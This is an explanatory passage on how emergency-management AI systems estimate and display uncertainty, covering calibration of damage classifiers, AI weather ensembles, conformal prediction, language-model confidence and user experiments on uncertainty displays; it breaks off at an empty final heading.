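# Uncertainty indicators, explanations and operational boundaries in emergency AI

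## How an AI system estimates its own uncertainty

An AI system that forecasts floods, maps damaged buildings or sorts emergency calls can be wrong because events are inherently unpredictable or because the model lacks relevant information. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric. For example, a storm measured as closely as instruments allow might still drop its heaviest rain on either of two valleys, and more training data will not settle which. The second kind, epistemic uncertainty, shrinks with better data or closer inspection. A damage classifier trained on timber houses in Florida has little basis for judging a collapsed concrete block in another country, even though an engineer at the site would have no doubt about the damage.

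A user should respond differently to uncertainty from chance and uncertainty from missing data. If a 30% chance of a levee overtopping reflects chance events, an emergency manager can treat it as odds, weigh the consequences of evacuating against those of a flood, and prepare for both outcomes. If the 30% comes from a model with no data on that river, the figure is not a meaningful probability, and it is more useful to get information elsewhere, such as from a gauge, a hydrologist who knows the river, or a crew on the bank. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by European science academies for the European Commission, warns that a system which forecasts floods well in one river basin may fail in another because the hydrology, sensors or historical records differ. A percentage alone does not show where the uncertainty comes from, and the methods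 that produce such percentages differ a good deal in how much of the uncertainty from missing data they capture.

### Classifier probabilities and recalibration

The commonest uncertainty figure is a by-product of classification. A neural network takes in an image of a building and computes one raw score for each class, say intact, damaged and destroyed. The softmax function then turns the raw scores z into probabilities:

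p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The formula produces positive numbers that add up to one, and the largest serves as the model's confidence. The formula does not guarantee that predictions made with a confidence of 0.9 are right nine times in ten, and only checking them against outcomes can establish whether they are.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and the usual measure of it is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the mean confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin b by the number of predictions n_b in it:

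ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model marks 1,000 buildings "destroyed", each at 90% confidence, and survey crews in the training region confirm 900 of them. Accuracy is 0.90, equal to the confidence, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. When the agency uses the model in a new region, the model again marks 1,000 buildings at 90%, but crews confirm only 720. All the predictions fall in one bin, so the ECE is |0.72 − 0.90| = 0.18. The number of buildings wrongly marked "destroyed" has risen from 100 to 280, but the map does not show this increase.

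An overall ECE can hide a problem of this size. If those 1,000 buildings are part of a map of 5,000 and the other 4,000 predictions are perfectly calibrated, the ECE drops to 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.036, which looks acceptable. An agency that sends crews to "destroyed" buildings needs the figure for that class. A useless model can also have a low ECE. A model that predicts the region's overall rate of destruction for every building is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish destroyed buildings from the rest.

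For this reason, researchers often add the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which penalises poor discrimination as well as poor calibration. In the example, it rises from 0.09 to 0.234. Relabelling all the new marks as 72% would lower it only to 0.202, because 280 buildings would still be marked wrongly. Good calibration also does not show which predictions to trust. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) points out that a well-calibrated model may give the same 70% to an easy case and a hard one.

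The standard fix for a miscalibrated classifier is temperature scaling. A developer sets aside some labelled cases, divides every raw score by a single number T before the softmax step, and picks the T that makes the labels of those cases most probable. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and the top class stays the same. If the only classes are "destroyed" and "not destroyed", a T of about 2.3 lowers 90% to 72%, the correction needed in the new region. But temperature scaling can only correct for conditions present in its labelled cases, so a developer with labels from the training region alone would settle on T = 1, because 90% is already right there.

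*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) measured how calibration worsens when satellite and aerial images are degraded. The study took 16 pretrained encoders (networks that turn an image into features for a classifier), fitted the temperature T on 400 clean images per dataset, and then added simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur to the test images. On clean images, average accuracy was 0.84 and the expected calibration error (ECE) of the main groups of encoders was around 0.035. Under the heaviest cloud, accuracy fell to 0.15 and ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 depending on the encoder. No classifier could do well through full cloud cover, but confidence did not fall with accuracy, and almost every model became overconfident. At a medium level of cloud, temperature scaling made almost no difference to the mean ECE of encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery,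 which was 0.403 with scaling and 0.400 without.

Lehmann and colleagues also tried a Gaussian-process output layer, which learns a distribution over possible classifiers rather than a single one. It roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the ECE on clean images. Choosing the encoder with the best calibration on clean images would not have avoided the problem, because the ranking on clean images had almost no relation to the ranking under moderate cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order). The clouds were simulated, and the data had land-use and scene labels but included no disasters. Still, the team found no calibration metric in any of the 152 papers on geospatial foundation models they reviewed, so an agency choosing such a model for damage mapping will usually have no published calibration figures to consult.

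*Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping* (2026) distinguishes a change in the proportion of damaged buildings between disasters from a change in how the damage looks. A change in proportion alone can be corrected exactly. Suppose half the buildings in the training region were destroyed, but only two in nine in the new region. If destroyed buildings look the same in both places, Bayes' rule lowers a 90% probability of destruction to exactly 72%. This change could account for the whole error in the worked example, and an estimate of the new destruction rate would fix the percentages. If the damage looks different, with flood-soaked interiors behind standing walls instead of flattened roofs, for example, no such formula applies.

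The 2026 BRIGHT challenge, a competition in mapping building damage across disasters, tested entrants on a wildfire that destroyed most of the buildings it affected and a hurricane that left most affected buildings damaged but standing. According to *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (2026), a model trained on a fixed mixture of past events is miscalibrated for both. The winning team classified the type of disaster first and reset its decision thresholds for that type. It also retrained its model on labels the model had assigned to the new images with high confidence, and combined several models. Together these steps raised its mean average precision, a detection score between 0 and 1, from 0.1095 to 0.1815. The relative gain is large but starts from a low base, and the score measures detection rather than calibration. Retraining a model on its own labels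 can also reinforce its mistakes.

Models of equal accuracy can differ greatly in how confident they are when they are wrong. *DamageArbiter* (Yang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers on 2,556 street-view images from Horseshoe Beach, Florida, after Hurricane Milton. It counted an error as overconfident when the model gave the wrong class a probability at least 0.4 higher than the right one. The best image-only model was right 74.3% of the time, and 70.6% of its errors were overconfident. A model that also used human-written captions was right 74.2% of the time and made no overconfident errors. That result alone doesn't show that captions make confidence estimates more reliable, because the measure covers only errors, and a model with low confidence in every answer would also score zero. The paper's own system, which arbitrates between an image model and a caption model, cut the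 overconfident share to 16.5%. Much of that reduction came from how the system reports confidence. When the two models agreed, it kept their shared answer and reported the caption model's lower probability.

There may be better ways to recalibrate a model. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) compared methods on general and medical images and found that calibration under shift was best when recalibration also included images unrelated to the task. This exposes the correction to at least some unfamiliar input, but the approach still needs to be tested on damage maps.

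### Ensembles

Weather forecasters have long estimated uncertainty by running a forecast many times from slightly different starting points and seeing how far the results diverge. If 13 of 51 runs put more than 100 mm of rain on a catchment, the forecast probability is about 25%. AI models can produce these runs with little computing. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2025) began operating its AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, alongside its physics-based ensemble on 1 July 2025. *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, ECMWF's guide for forecasters, reports that a forecast takes less than a minute on a single graphics processor.

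The inputs are an analysis of the current atmosphere, built from observations, and a set of small perturbations to it. Of the 51 ensemble members, one (the control) starts from the unperturbed analysis, and the other 50 each start from a different perturbed version. For each member, the network takes in the starting state plus random noise and outputs the state six hours later, which becomes the next input. Sixty of these steps produce a 15-day forecast. The user gets 51 possible forecasts and can count how many predict a given event.

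Getting the noise to produce realistic differences was the hard part. As Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, explain, earlier AI weather models learned by minimising squared error. When a storm might pass north or south of a city, the forecast with the lowest squared error is a blur in between, and blurred members resemble each other too much. ECMWF trained AIFS ENS on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) instead. For members x_i and an outcome y it is

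CRPS = mean |x_i − y| − ½ × mean |x_i − x_j|

and lower is better. Members close to the outcome lower the score, and so does spread among the members, so a tight cluster around the wrong value does badly. Training on this score pushes the network to shape the noise into plausible variation.

Google DeepMind has worked on both of the main designs. Its GenCast is a diffusion model, which starts from pure noise and refines it over many passes for each forecast step. Its later Functional Generative Networks use CRPS training and need only one pass. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) based its AI ensemble, AIGEFS, on DeepMind's GraphCast. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) dates the launch to December 2025 and reports that AIGEFS extends useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours over NOAA's physics ensemble. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational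 Verification* describes a hybrid that pools 31 AI members with 31 physics members and consistently beats either set alone. These are NOAA's own assessments, and they concern skill, not calibration. The hybrid result makes sense, since two kinds of model are less likely to share a mistake.

The basic check on an ensemble compares its spread with its error. If the members typically differ from their mean by 2°C, that mean should typically miss the outcome by about 2°C. According to Lang and Magnusson's figures, AIFS ENS has too much spread for a range of upper-air variables. Its probabilities are therefore less confident than they should be, which is the opposite of the classifier's fault. Lang and Magnusson suspect that the starting perturbations, which ECMWF took from the physics ensemble, are too large for a model with smaller errors.

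Results are more mixed near the ground. Lang and Magnusson report improvements of up to 25% for upper-air variables and better temperature forecasts at two metres, but worse forecasts of the ten-metre winds that can bring down trees and power lines. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found the raw physics ensemble substantially better for ten-metre wind at every lead time, both on CRPS and on how often its stated ranges contained the observed wind. Both comparisons predate ECMWF's upgrade of both systems on 12 May 2026.

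Emergency services need the probabilities most in extreme events, for which the published evidence is mostly case studies. In April 2025, Storm Hans dropped as much as 446 mm of rain in 24 hours on the southern Alps. ECMWF's AI and physics-based ensembles both gave early notice that an extreme event was possible, but both underestimated the peak. The AI ensemble underestimated it by more, probably in part because its grid points are about 30 km apart, compared with 9 km for the physics model. Two weeks later, in a French heatwave, the AI ensemble came closer to the observed temperatures from about seven days ahead. Both cases fit the general pattern in the forecasters' guide, where AIFS ENS usually beats conventional models on temperature extremes but makes some windstorms too weak. Two events cannot show whether extreme rain occurs 10% of the time when the forecast chance is 10%, and checking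 this requires many years of data on rare events.

If no ensemble member shows a disaster, that is weak evidence that none will happen. Even in a perfect ensemble of 51 members, an event with a true probability of 1% will be missing from all of them about 60% of the time.

The deeper weakness is that all 51 ensemble members use the same learned weights and differ only in the starting state and the noise. If the training data held nothing like the coming storm, all the members are wrong together and the spread may stay small. The spread therefore reflects uncertainty from chance much better than uncertainty from gaps in the training data. Spread can also come from a technical fault. An ECMWF chart shows local uncertainty of 8 to 14°C over the southern Andes, which can arise because the pressure level on the chart is underground there.

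The same method can be used for image classifiers with separately trained networks instead of noise, on the theory that independent networks will disagree about unfamiliar input. Lehmann and colleagues trained five classifiers per encoder and averaged them. This helped somewhat under moderate cloud, but for one encoder it made calibration worse under the heaviest cloud. All five classifiers used the same frozen features, which limited how much they could disagree.

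### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses the output of any trained model, even a badly calibrated one, to produce a set of answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate. The user receives this set instead of one answer with a percentage. The method requires labelled cases that the model did not train on and an error rate the user will accept.

Suppose there are 99 labelled buildings and the chosen error rate is 10%. Each building's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to its true class. *Flood Risk Follows Valleys, Not Grids* (2026) gives the rank of the threshold as (1 − 0.10) × (99 + 1) = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the system keeps every class for a new building that scores 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.15. A building with a 95% probability of being destroyed gets the set {destroyed}. One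 with probabilities of 60% for destroyed, 30% for damaged and 10% for intact gets {destroyed, damaged}.

This works because, if the new building comes from the same source as the other 99, its unknown score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked. Ninety of those places are at or below the threshold, so the set contains the true class at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model produces larger sets.

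The proof assumes that nothing distinguishes the new building from the calibration buildings, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. A new disaster breaks this condition. If roofs in the new region look unfamiliar, the true classes there will tend to have higher scores, and the new building is more likely to rank in the top ten. If 28% of the new scores exceed 0.85, the sets will contain the true class 72% of the time but still be labelled 90%. The guarantee is also an average over all buildings. In a town where 5% of the buildings are destroyed, a procedure could leave the true class out of the set for every destroyed building and still meet the 90% guarantee.

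*Flood Risk Follows Valleys, Not Grids* applies the method to maps of flash-flood susceptibility in Himachal Pradesh, India, giving every pixel a lower and an upper bound. It treats the width between the bounds as epistemic uncertainty. That seems to claim too much, because a high conformal score can result from chance as easily as from a lack of knowledge, and the method does not separate the two.

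It is hard to predict how far coverage (the share of prediction sets that contain the true answer) will fall when the data change. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight supply-chain classification tasks through the first months of COVID-19. Although all eight underwent the same shift over time, coverage fell by less than 1% in some and by more than 70% in others. Standard tests for a change in the data flagged all eight tasks, but the test results barely correlated with the loss of coverage.

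Nisfer, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test on emergency data in *Conformal Risk Control for Sentinel-1 Flood Maps under Event Shift*. They used a related method to set a cut-off for marking a pixel as water, so that the expected share of missed water stays at or below 10%. The labels include permanent rivers and lakes as well as floodwater. For each of ten flood events, they trained and calibrated on the other events, then tested the cut-off on the one left out. The table gives four of the ten. Overlap is the area that both the map and the labels mark as water, divided by the area that either marks as water, so a perfect map scores 1.

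| Event left out | Share of water missed (target 0.10) | Mapped area ÷ true water area | Overlap at ordinary 50% cut-off | Overlap at conformal cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia | 0.173 | 5.7 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Nigeria (4 scenes) | 0.199 | 4.6 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Mekong | 0 | 4.2 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| United States | 0 | 21.6 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The events in Somalia and Nigeria missed the target. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees an average over similar scenes rather than a result for any single event, but that guarantee is little help to a relief team in Somalia. The other eight events met the target because the procedure chose a cut-off of zero and marked every valid pixel as water, which produces a map that misses no water but is useless.

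The cut-off was already zero before the method was applied to the new event, so the model caused it, not the move to a new place. Nisfer and colleagues used a grid of cut-offs whose smallest positive value was 1/512. For that value to fail, the average calibration scene must have had more than 8% of its water pixels at a flood probability below 0.2%. The network therefore rated a good part of the water as almost certainly dry land, even in scenes from the events it had trained on. With such a model, conformal methods maintain their guarantee by sacrificing precision.

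One remedy is to recalibrate on labelled scenes from the event itself. Nisfer and colleagues tried this with 10, 20 or 50 scenes and counted how often the result met the target with a cut-off above zero. This happened in about 1% of trials with ten scenes and 8% with twenty, though the two figures cover different groups of events. With fifty, it happened in 24 of 30 trials for Paraguay and in none for India or the United States. Part of the difficulty is that a small sample requires a safety margin. The observed miss rate can be no higher than 1% with ten scenes and 8.2% with fifty, and with fewer than nine scenes no cut-off qualifies. Fifty expert-labelled scenes would be hard to obtain in the first days of a flood. The study covers one dataset and one kind of model, so a better network might need far fewer scenes.

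### Confidence that a language model puts into words

Someone using a language model to help sort emergency calls can ask it how sure it is. The model takes in the case and the request for a confidence level, then generates a phrase such as "90%" or "almost certainly" token by token, as it does any other text. No step compares the phrase with a record of past cases. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that training on text teaches a model how people talk when they feel sure, but not whether they turned out to be correct. The paper advocates a different kind of model, so it has a reason to put things starkly.

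*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on local hardware, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not the answer is right. The same paper notes that the spread of probabilities over the next token, which software can read directly, separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than the stated confidence does. It also cites work that finds signals of likely correctness inside the network, running in a different direction from the signals that govern stated confidence. The models therefore contain at least some information about their own errors that their stated confidence does not reflect, so a developer with access to the token probabilities should use those instead.

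A model's wording is little better than a numerical score as a guide to its uncertainty. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) collected answers to multiple-choice knowledge questions and examined those phrased with strong certainty. Of these strongly worded answers, 15% were wrong for GPT-4o, compared with 39% and 49% for the larger and smaller of two Llama 3.1 models. The Llama models were about equally accurate whether their wording was strong or hesitant, so the wording carried almost no information about accuracy. GPT-4o's error rate for strongly worded answers was 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin, a gap that would affect an emergency line serving callers in several languages. All three models date from 2024, and current large models may well do better. The 2026 result for small models suggests that the problem persists in models small enough for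 an agency to host itself. Neither set of figures comes from emergency calls or triage.

An agency could also recalibrate the model's confidence levels by running it on several hundred past calls with known outcomes and replacing each level with the accuracy observed at that level. If the model outputs 95% confidence on nearly every call but is right on 80% of them, the corrected display will show 80% for nearly all of them. That figure is well calibrated, but it does not help a dispatcher with two calls waiting decide which answer to check.

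## How uncertainty is displayed and what people do with it

An uncertainty estimate changes what happens in an emergency only if someone reads it and acts differently. A system can show a duty officer a 20% chance of flooding as a number, a phrase, a coloured light, a band on a chart, a shaded map or a graded alarm, and people misread each in a different way.

### Display formats and how people misread them

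| Format | Example | Typical misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "20% chance of flooding" | Readers guess what the 20% refers to: part of the area, part of the day, or the whole event |
| Verbal term | "Flooding is unlikely" | Readers attach different numbers to the same word, often nearer 50% than the forecaster meant |
| Traffic-light colour | Green, yellow or red beside an AI suggestion | Two suggestions with the same colour look equally good, and a small difference across a cut-off looks large |
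| Band | Shaded range around a forecast river level | Readers are unsure whether values near the edge are as likely as values in the middle |
| Hurricane cone | Area where the storm's centre will probably travel | Readers take the cone for the size of the storm and feel safe outside it |
| Ensemble tracks | One line on the map for each simulation | Readers worry too much if a line happens to cross their town, and too little if none does |
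| Shaded map | Stronger colour for higher risk | Faint colour looks like safety |
| Graded alarm | "Low", "moderate", "high" | Readers react to the change from the last grade, and confuse likelihood with severity |

Most people can make sense of a percentage, but they often misunderstand which event it refers to. Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2020) reviewed 327 studies in *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities*. In several of them, a large share of the public could not give the standard meaning of a 30% chance of rain, which is that rain falls somewhere in the forecast area on 30% of days like today. When one team instead counted "30% of simulations predict rain in the area" as the right answer, the vast majority got it right. An emergency display for floods should therefore state the place, period and water depth that a probability refers to. An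 officer who thinks "20% chance of flooding" refers to one street, when it refers to a whole district, will misjudge the risk even if the number is perfectly calibrated.

The forecast period can mislead people too. Ripberger and colleagues cite two studies in which both experts and non-experts judged an event more likely towards the end of the period. People told of a possible flood "this week" would expect it on Friday rather than Monday, which gives them a reason to put off preparing. People also tend to see forecasts with high numbers as more accurate. An "80% chance that the river stays within its banks" may seem more accurate than a "20% chance of flooding", although the two mean the same thing.

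Words are easy to pass on over a radio but hard to act on. If an officer should act on any risk above 10%, "unlikely" does not show whether the forecast is above or below that threshold. According to Ripberger and colleagues, people also seem to interpret forecasts in line with their existing beliefs more readily when the forecasts use words rather than numbers or pictures. The evidence on words is weaker than the evidence on numbers, because the reviewers gave studies of verbal terms low scores for validity. Evidence that people confuse likelihood with severity is also limited, because few studies have examined it. For graded alarms, the review describes a "trend effect", in which a "moderate" risk worries people more if yesterday's risk was "low" than if it was "high".

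Forecasters have traditionally drawn the hurricane cone wide enough to contain the storm's centre about two times in three. The cone does not show how far wind, rain and surge extend from the centre. It widens because the forecast becomes less certain with time, but readers can easily conclude that the storm will grow. A map of ensemble tracks has no edge that readers could mistake for a safety line. However, it can make a town under one of 51 lines look singled out, even though that town is in hardly more danger than a neighbouring town between two lines.

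### The cost-loss rule

The best argument for showing a probability is that people often need to act well before a bad outcome becomes the likely one. Suppose a precaution costs C and fully prevents a loss L. Anyone who takes the precaution pays C. Anyone who does not take it faces an average loss of p × L, where p is the probability of the event. Acting is cheaper on average when

p × L > C, or p > C / L

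If a town can spend 1 million on temporary barriers to avoid 10 million of flood damage, it should put them up whenever the chance of a flood is above 10%. With a 20% forecast, doing nothing costs 2 million on average, twice the cost of the barriers. But a forecaster who has to give a single answer will say "no flood expected", which is right four times in five, and the barriers will stay in storage. Over 100 such forecasts, the town would lose about 200 million in 20 floods. Putting up the barriers every time would cost 100 million, even though about 80 of those forecasts would not be followed by a flood.

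A miscalibrated probability can remove the whole advantage. If the model gives 5% on those same 100 occasions, the officer sees that 5% is below the 10% threshold and leaves the barriers in storage. The officer expects an average loss of 0.5 million, but the true figure is still 2 million. The town is 1 million worse off per forecast than if it had acted, the same result as with "no flood expected", except that the forecast now seems to justify the decision. A forecast of 12% would also have been wrong, but it would have led to the right decision, so calibration matters most around the thresholds at which people act.

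The town also needs forecasts that distinguish dangerous days from safe ones. Over 100 days, the single best answer each day might be "no flood expected", even though the risk is 20% on ten of the days and 1% on the other 90. Never acting would cost 29 million on average, and always acting would cost 100 million. If the town could see the probabilities, it could act only on the ten riskier days, which would cost 10 million for barriers plus an average of 9 million in floods on the other days, or 19 million in total. A model that gave the overall average of 2.9% every day would be well calibrated, but it would save the town nothing compared with never acting.

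Users also differ in their thresholds. A nursing home that needs hours to move its residents may have good reason to act at a 2% chance of flooding, while a warehouse with little to lose might wait for 40%. A plain "flood" or "no flood" forecast uses one threshold, chosen by whoever issues it, and that threshold will be wrong for many of the people who receive the forecast.

The rule makes several simplifying assumptions. If the barriers stop only half the damage, the threshold doubles to 20%. A town that could not recover from a 10 million loss should act at a lower probability than the rule gives. The rule also assumes the town must act now or not at all, but a town that expects a better forecast in six hours may do well to wait if that still leaves time to build the barriers. Where lives are at stake, a forecast can't determine how to weigh them against money, so someone has to decide.

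### Experiments with forecast probabilities

Much of the evidence on whether people apply anything like this rule comes from the psychologist Susan Joslyn's group at the University of Washington. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), a doctoral thesis that Joslyn supervised, describes an experiment with 304 students. Each student played a road manager who decided on 120 winter nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $6,000, so the threshold for salting was a one-in-six chance of a freeze, or 17% in the game's whole-number probabilities.

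All the students saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature, and a control group saw nothing else. Other groups also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, the same chance as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"), or a recommendation from a computer that applied the 17% threshold. LeClerc calculated how far each student's choices fell short of the best possible ones, using the true probability for each night so that luck did not affect the result. The main results cover the 150 students who began with the more accurate of two sets of forecasts.

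| Shown with the temperature | Average shortfall per night | Salted when risk was 10–16% (not worth it) | Did not salt when risk was 17–23% (worth it) | Trust in forecast (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 30% | 51% | 2.14 |
| Percentage | $223 | 10% | 65% | 2.58 |
| Frequency | $205 | 21% | 54% | 2.82 |
| Recommendation | $293 | 22% | 51% | 2.21 |

Students who saw a probability made better decisions than those who saw only a temperature, and they trusted the forecasts more. It made no significant difference whether the probability was a percentage or a frequency. Students who received the computer's recommendation did not do significantly better than the control group, although following it would have led to the best choice every night. They knew that the computer accounted for uncertainty and cost, but not how.

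But just above the threshold, students shown a percentage did worse than students shown no probability, failing to salt on 65% of the nights when it was worthwhile. Most students described their strategy loosely, but those in the percentage group who reported a cut-off put it at about 31% on average, nearly twice the right figure. A town using that cut-off would leave its barriers in storage at a probability of 20%. Only 2 of the 155 students who saw probabilities described anything like comparing the cost of salt with the penalty.

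The shortfalls are also large in absolute terms. On LeClerc's figures, a student who ignored the forecasts and salted every night would have fallen short by only about $38 a night on average, much less than any of the four groups. The payment scheme may partly explain this. Students earned a dollar for every $1,000 they had left above $24,000, the amount that remained after salting every night. Salting every night therefore earned nothing, and students who gambled and lost were paid no less. Emergency managers face different incentives, so the comparison between groups is more informative than the overall level of risk-taking.

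LeClerc also doubled the forecast errors for half of the nights. On comparable nights when salting was the right choice, students with probabilities then salted more often (72%, up from 64%), while students without them salted less often (58%, down from 63%), apparently because the latter had lost faith in the forecasts. However, the benefit of probabilities disappeared among the 134 students who saw the inaccurate forecasts first. On those nights, the shortfall was $452 with a percentage and $453 with a temperature alone. An AI system may make its worst forecasts in its first weeks in a new region, so a good uncertainty display might not help much if users have already seen the system fail.

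The wider literature is more positive. Ripberger and colleagues conclude that simple probabilistic forecasts beat single-answer forecasts "in almost all situations and by almost all metrics", and they rate the studies behind this conclusion as the strongest in their review. However, Joslyn is an author of at least eight of the 15 studies they cite for this central claim, and several used versions of the same salting game. The results therefore come from fewer independent teams and tasks than the count of 327 studies might suggest. The later journal version, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, concludes more cautiously that probabilities generally improve decisions if communicators present them appropriately.

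The benefit does not seem to require training in statistics. Joslyn's *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* (2021) reports that it extends to users without higher education. But Ripberger and colleagues found less research on how different kinds of people use probabilities than on any other main topic in their review.

### Maps and time pressure

LeClerc's students worked through the game at their own pace. A set of three wildfire experiments with 180 people came closer to emergency conditions. Participants used one of five map designs or a written description to make decisions about a fire whose extent was uncertain, and they earned more for better decisions. With enough time to think, they did about equally well with every format. Under time pressure, they did best with a map in the colours of the spectrum, ahead of maps that followed more careful cartographic design, while text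 and a simplified boundary line were among the worst formats. An agency that tests its displays on staff who have plenty of time could easily choose the wrong one for a control room.

Maps often mark low or uncertain values by fading the colour, which seems to be risky. *Transparent Risks* reports a series of experiments in which people chose to evacuate less often when a map showed risk through transparency than when it showed the same information in other ways. Hue made no difference, and clear borders between risk levels reduced the effect but did not remove it. People probably evacuated less because they saw faint zones as less dangerous.

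Displays can also make people more cautious. *Volcanic hazard map visualisation affects cognition and crisis decision-making* tracked the eye movements of 81 people who lived near a New Zealand volcano while they read maps of a hypothetical eruption. Some maps showed each hazard's footprint separately, and others merged the hazards into zones ranked from low to high. With the merged zones, people could perceive a greater threat, look at the map less and make more cautious decisions under pressure. Whether that caution was right depends on the true risk and what people would lose by leaving, so a higher evacuation rate alone does not make one map better than another.

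A map can also change how much uncertainty people perceive without changing what they do. In a comparison of formats for sea-ice forecasts, participants inferred different amounts of uncertainty from different displays, but their decisions did not differ consistently. Experts inferred more uncertainty than non-experts and made more economically sensible choices. Expertise may therefore matter more than design for some displays.

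Sometimes there is no trustworthy probability to map. After a nuclear accident, the plume's path depends on the weather and on the amount and timing of the release, which may remain unknown for days. The European CONFIDENCE project dealt with uncertainty in such emergencies. Developers in this field have shown planners uncertainty through maps and visual "robustness" indicators, which generally mark how well a protective measure would still work if the assumptions changed. They tried such tools on six occasions in different countries and judged the visual approach promising for expert planners. This judgement rests on expert feedback and does not show that planners made better decisions. An exercise-based project in the UK also concluded that emergency managers need better ways to see geographical uncertainty. Its researchers favoured presenting several distinct scenarios, partly because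 a fully numerical treatment may not be possible.

Interviews suggest that decision-makers want to know where a number comes from. Dhungana interviewed 17 scientists and 15 decision-makers in emergency management for *A conceptual framework for communicating 'Uncertainty of Scientific model'*. The scientists mostly expressed uncertainty as probabilities. The decision-makers stressed the context of the modelling, and their version of the framework includes which data the modellers used, what they assumed and how confident they were. An officer would need this information to tell a river with genuinely even odds from one on which the model has no data.

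Tests with working emergency staff are rarer than laboratory experiments. Herzog and Hertwig added several ways of showing probabilistic forecasts to the online system that the German National Weather Service runs for fire brigade coordination centres, and tracked their use over time. This design suits the problem because people who see such forecasts every week have a chance to learn how often a 20% warning comes true, while a student in a laboratory has only an hour or so.

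### Confidence scores beside an AI system's answer

An AI system that classifies calls or buildings usually proposes an answer with a confidence score beside it, whereas a forecast leaves the decision open. The user then has to decide whether to accept the system's answer. A low score helps only if the user can do better than the model on the doubtful case, for example by looking at the photograph again or asking the caller another question. Otherwise, the warning slows the decision without making it more accurate.

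*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) compared two ways of displaying an AI system's uncertainty. The 104 participants, about half of them students, answered ten customer emails about Wi-Fi adapters with help from a system that ranked eight possible replies. One group saw a decimal number beside each reply, and the other saw a traffic light. Everyone knew that the system's top choice was right 80% of the time. For two of the ten emails, the right reply ranked second, and the top reply had a yellow light or a number below 0.80.

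Numbers worked better for one of these two emails and traffic lights for the other. In the first case, the wrong reply scored 0.50 and the right one 0.24, which the traffic-light group saw as yellow and red. In the number group, 96% chose correctly, compared with 84% of the traffic-light group, probably because the red light put people off the right answer. In the other email, the replies scored 0.57 and 0.43, and both had yellow lights. Here 88% of the traffic-light group chose correctly, but only 66% of the number group did. Seeing two equal colours seems to have made people compare the replies themselves, whereas people who saw numbers always had one reply with a higher score.

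The cut-offs between colours had a lot of influence here, so whoever sets them in a real system is partly deciding how users behave. Two emails are too few to support further conclusions, especially as they differed in difficulty and appeared in a fixed order. The groups also differed significantly on a third email, and the researchers could not explain why. Everyone who used the AI system saw some indicator, so the study cannot show whether either format was better than no indicator.

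Markus and colleagues describe earlier results on confidence displays as mixed, citing Zhang and colleagues (2020) among others. In one experiment they summarise, confidence percentages had little effect on how far people relied on a model when they also knew its overall accuracy. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a more encouraging study of skin cancer screening, in which participants adjusted their reliance more appropriately when the system expressed uncertainty as a frequency. Neither result comes from an emergency, and frequencies had no reliable advantage in the road-salting game, so it is premature to treat them as a general solution.

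A language model can also express uncertainty in its answer, as in "this may be a cardiac arrest, but I'm not certain". Such a phrase is as ambiguous as other verbal terms, and it is useful only if the model hedges more often when it is wrong. Suppose a model sorts 100 calls and gets 20 wrong. If it hedges on ten of the wrong answers and ten of the right ones, a dispatcher who checks the 20 hedged calls can find half of the errors. If it hedges on 20 calls at random, checking those calls will find about four errors.

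General disclaimers may reduce trust. Ripberger and colleagues cite research in which broad statements that nobody can know what will happen made people trust forecasts less, even though specific probabilities tend to raise trust. This research was on weather and climate forecasts, but a standing notice that "AI can make mistakes" has the same fault because it applies equally to every case. Trust may also depend on who appears to express the doubt. In *Perceiving uncertainty* (2026), a pilot study in which 18 people planned routes for underwater vehicles, an AI agent cast doubt on the participants' own performance, and the realism of its face affected how much they trusted it.

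*A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) describes Climate RADAR, a disaster system that uses a language model to write recommendations for residents, volunteers and officials. It tags each recommendation with its data sources and an uncertainty estimate. In a study with 52 people, those who received these recommendations reported a lower mental workload than those who received generic alerts (41.2 against 58.7 on a standard questionnaire). But the recommendations were also more specific and personal than the alerts, so the study doesn't show whether the tags helped, hindered or made no difference.

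### A display for emergency call takers

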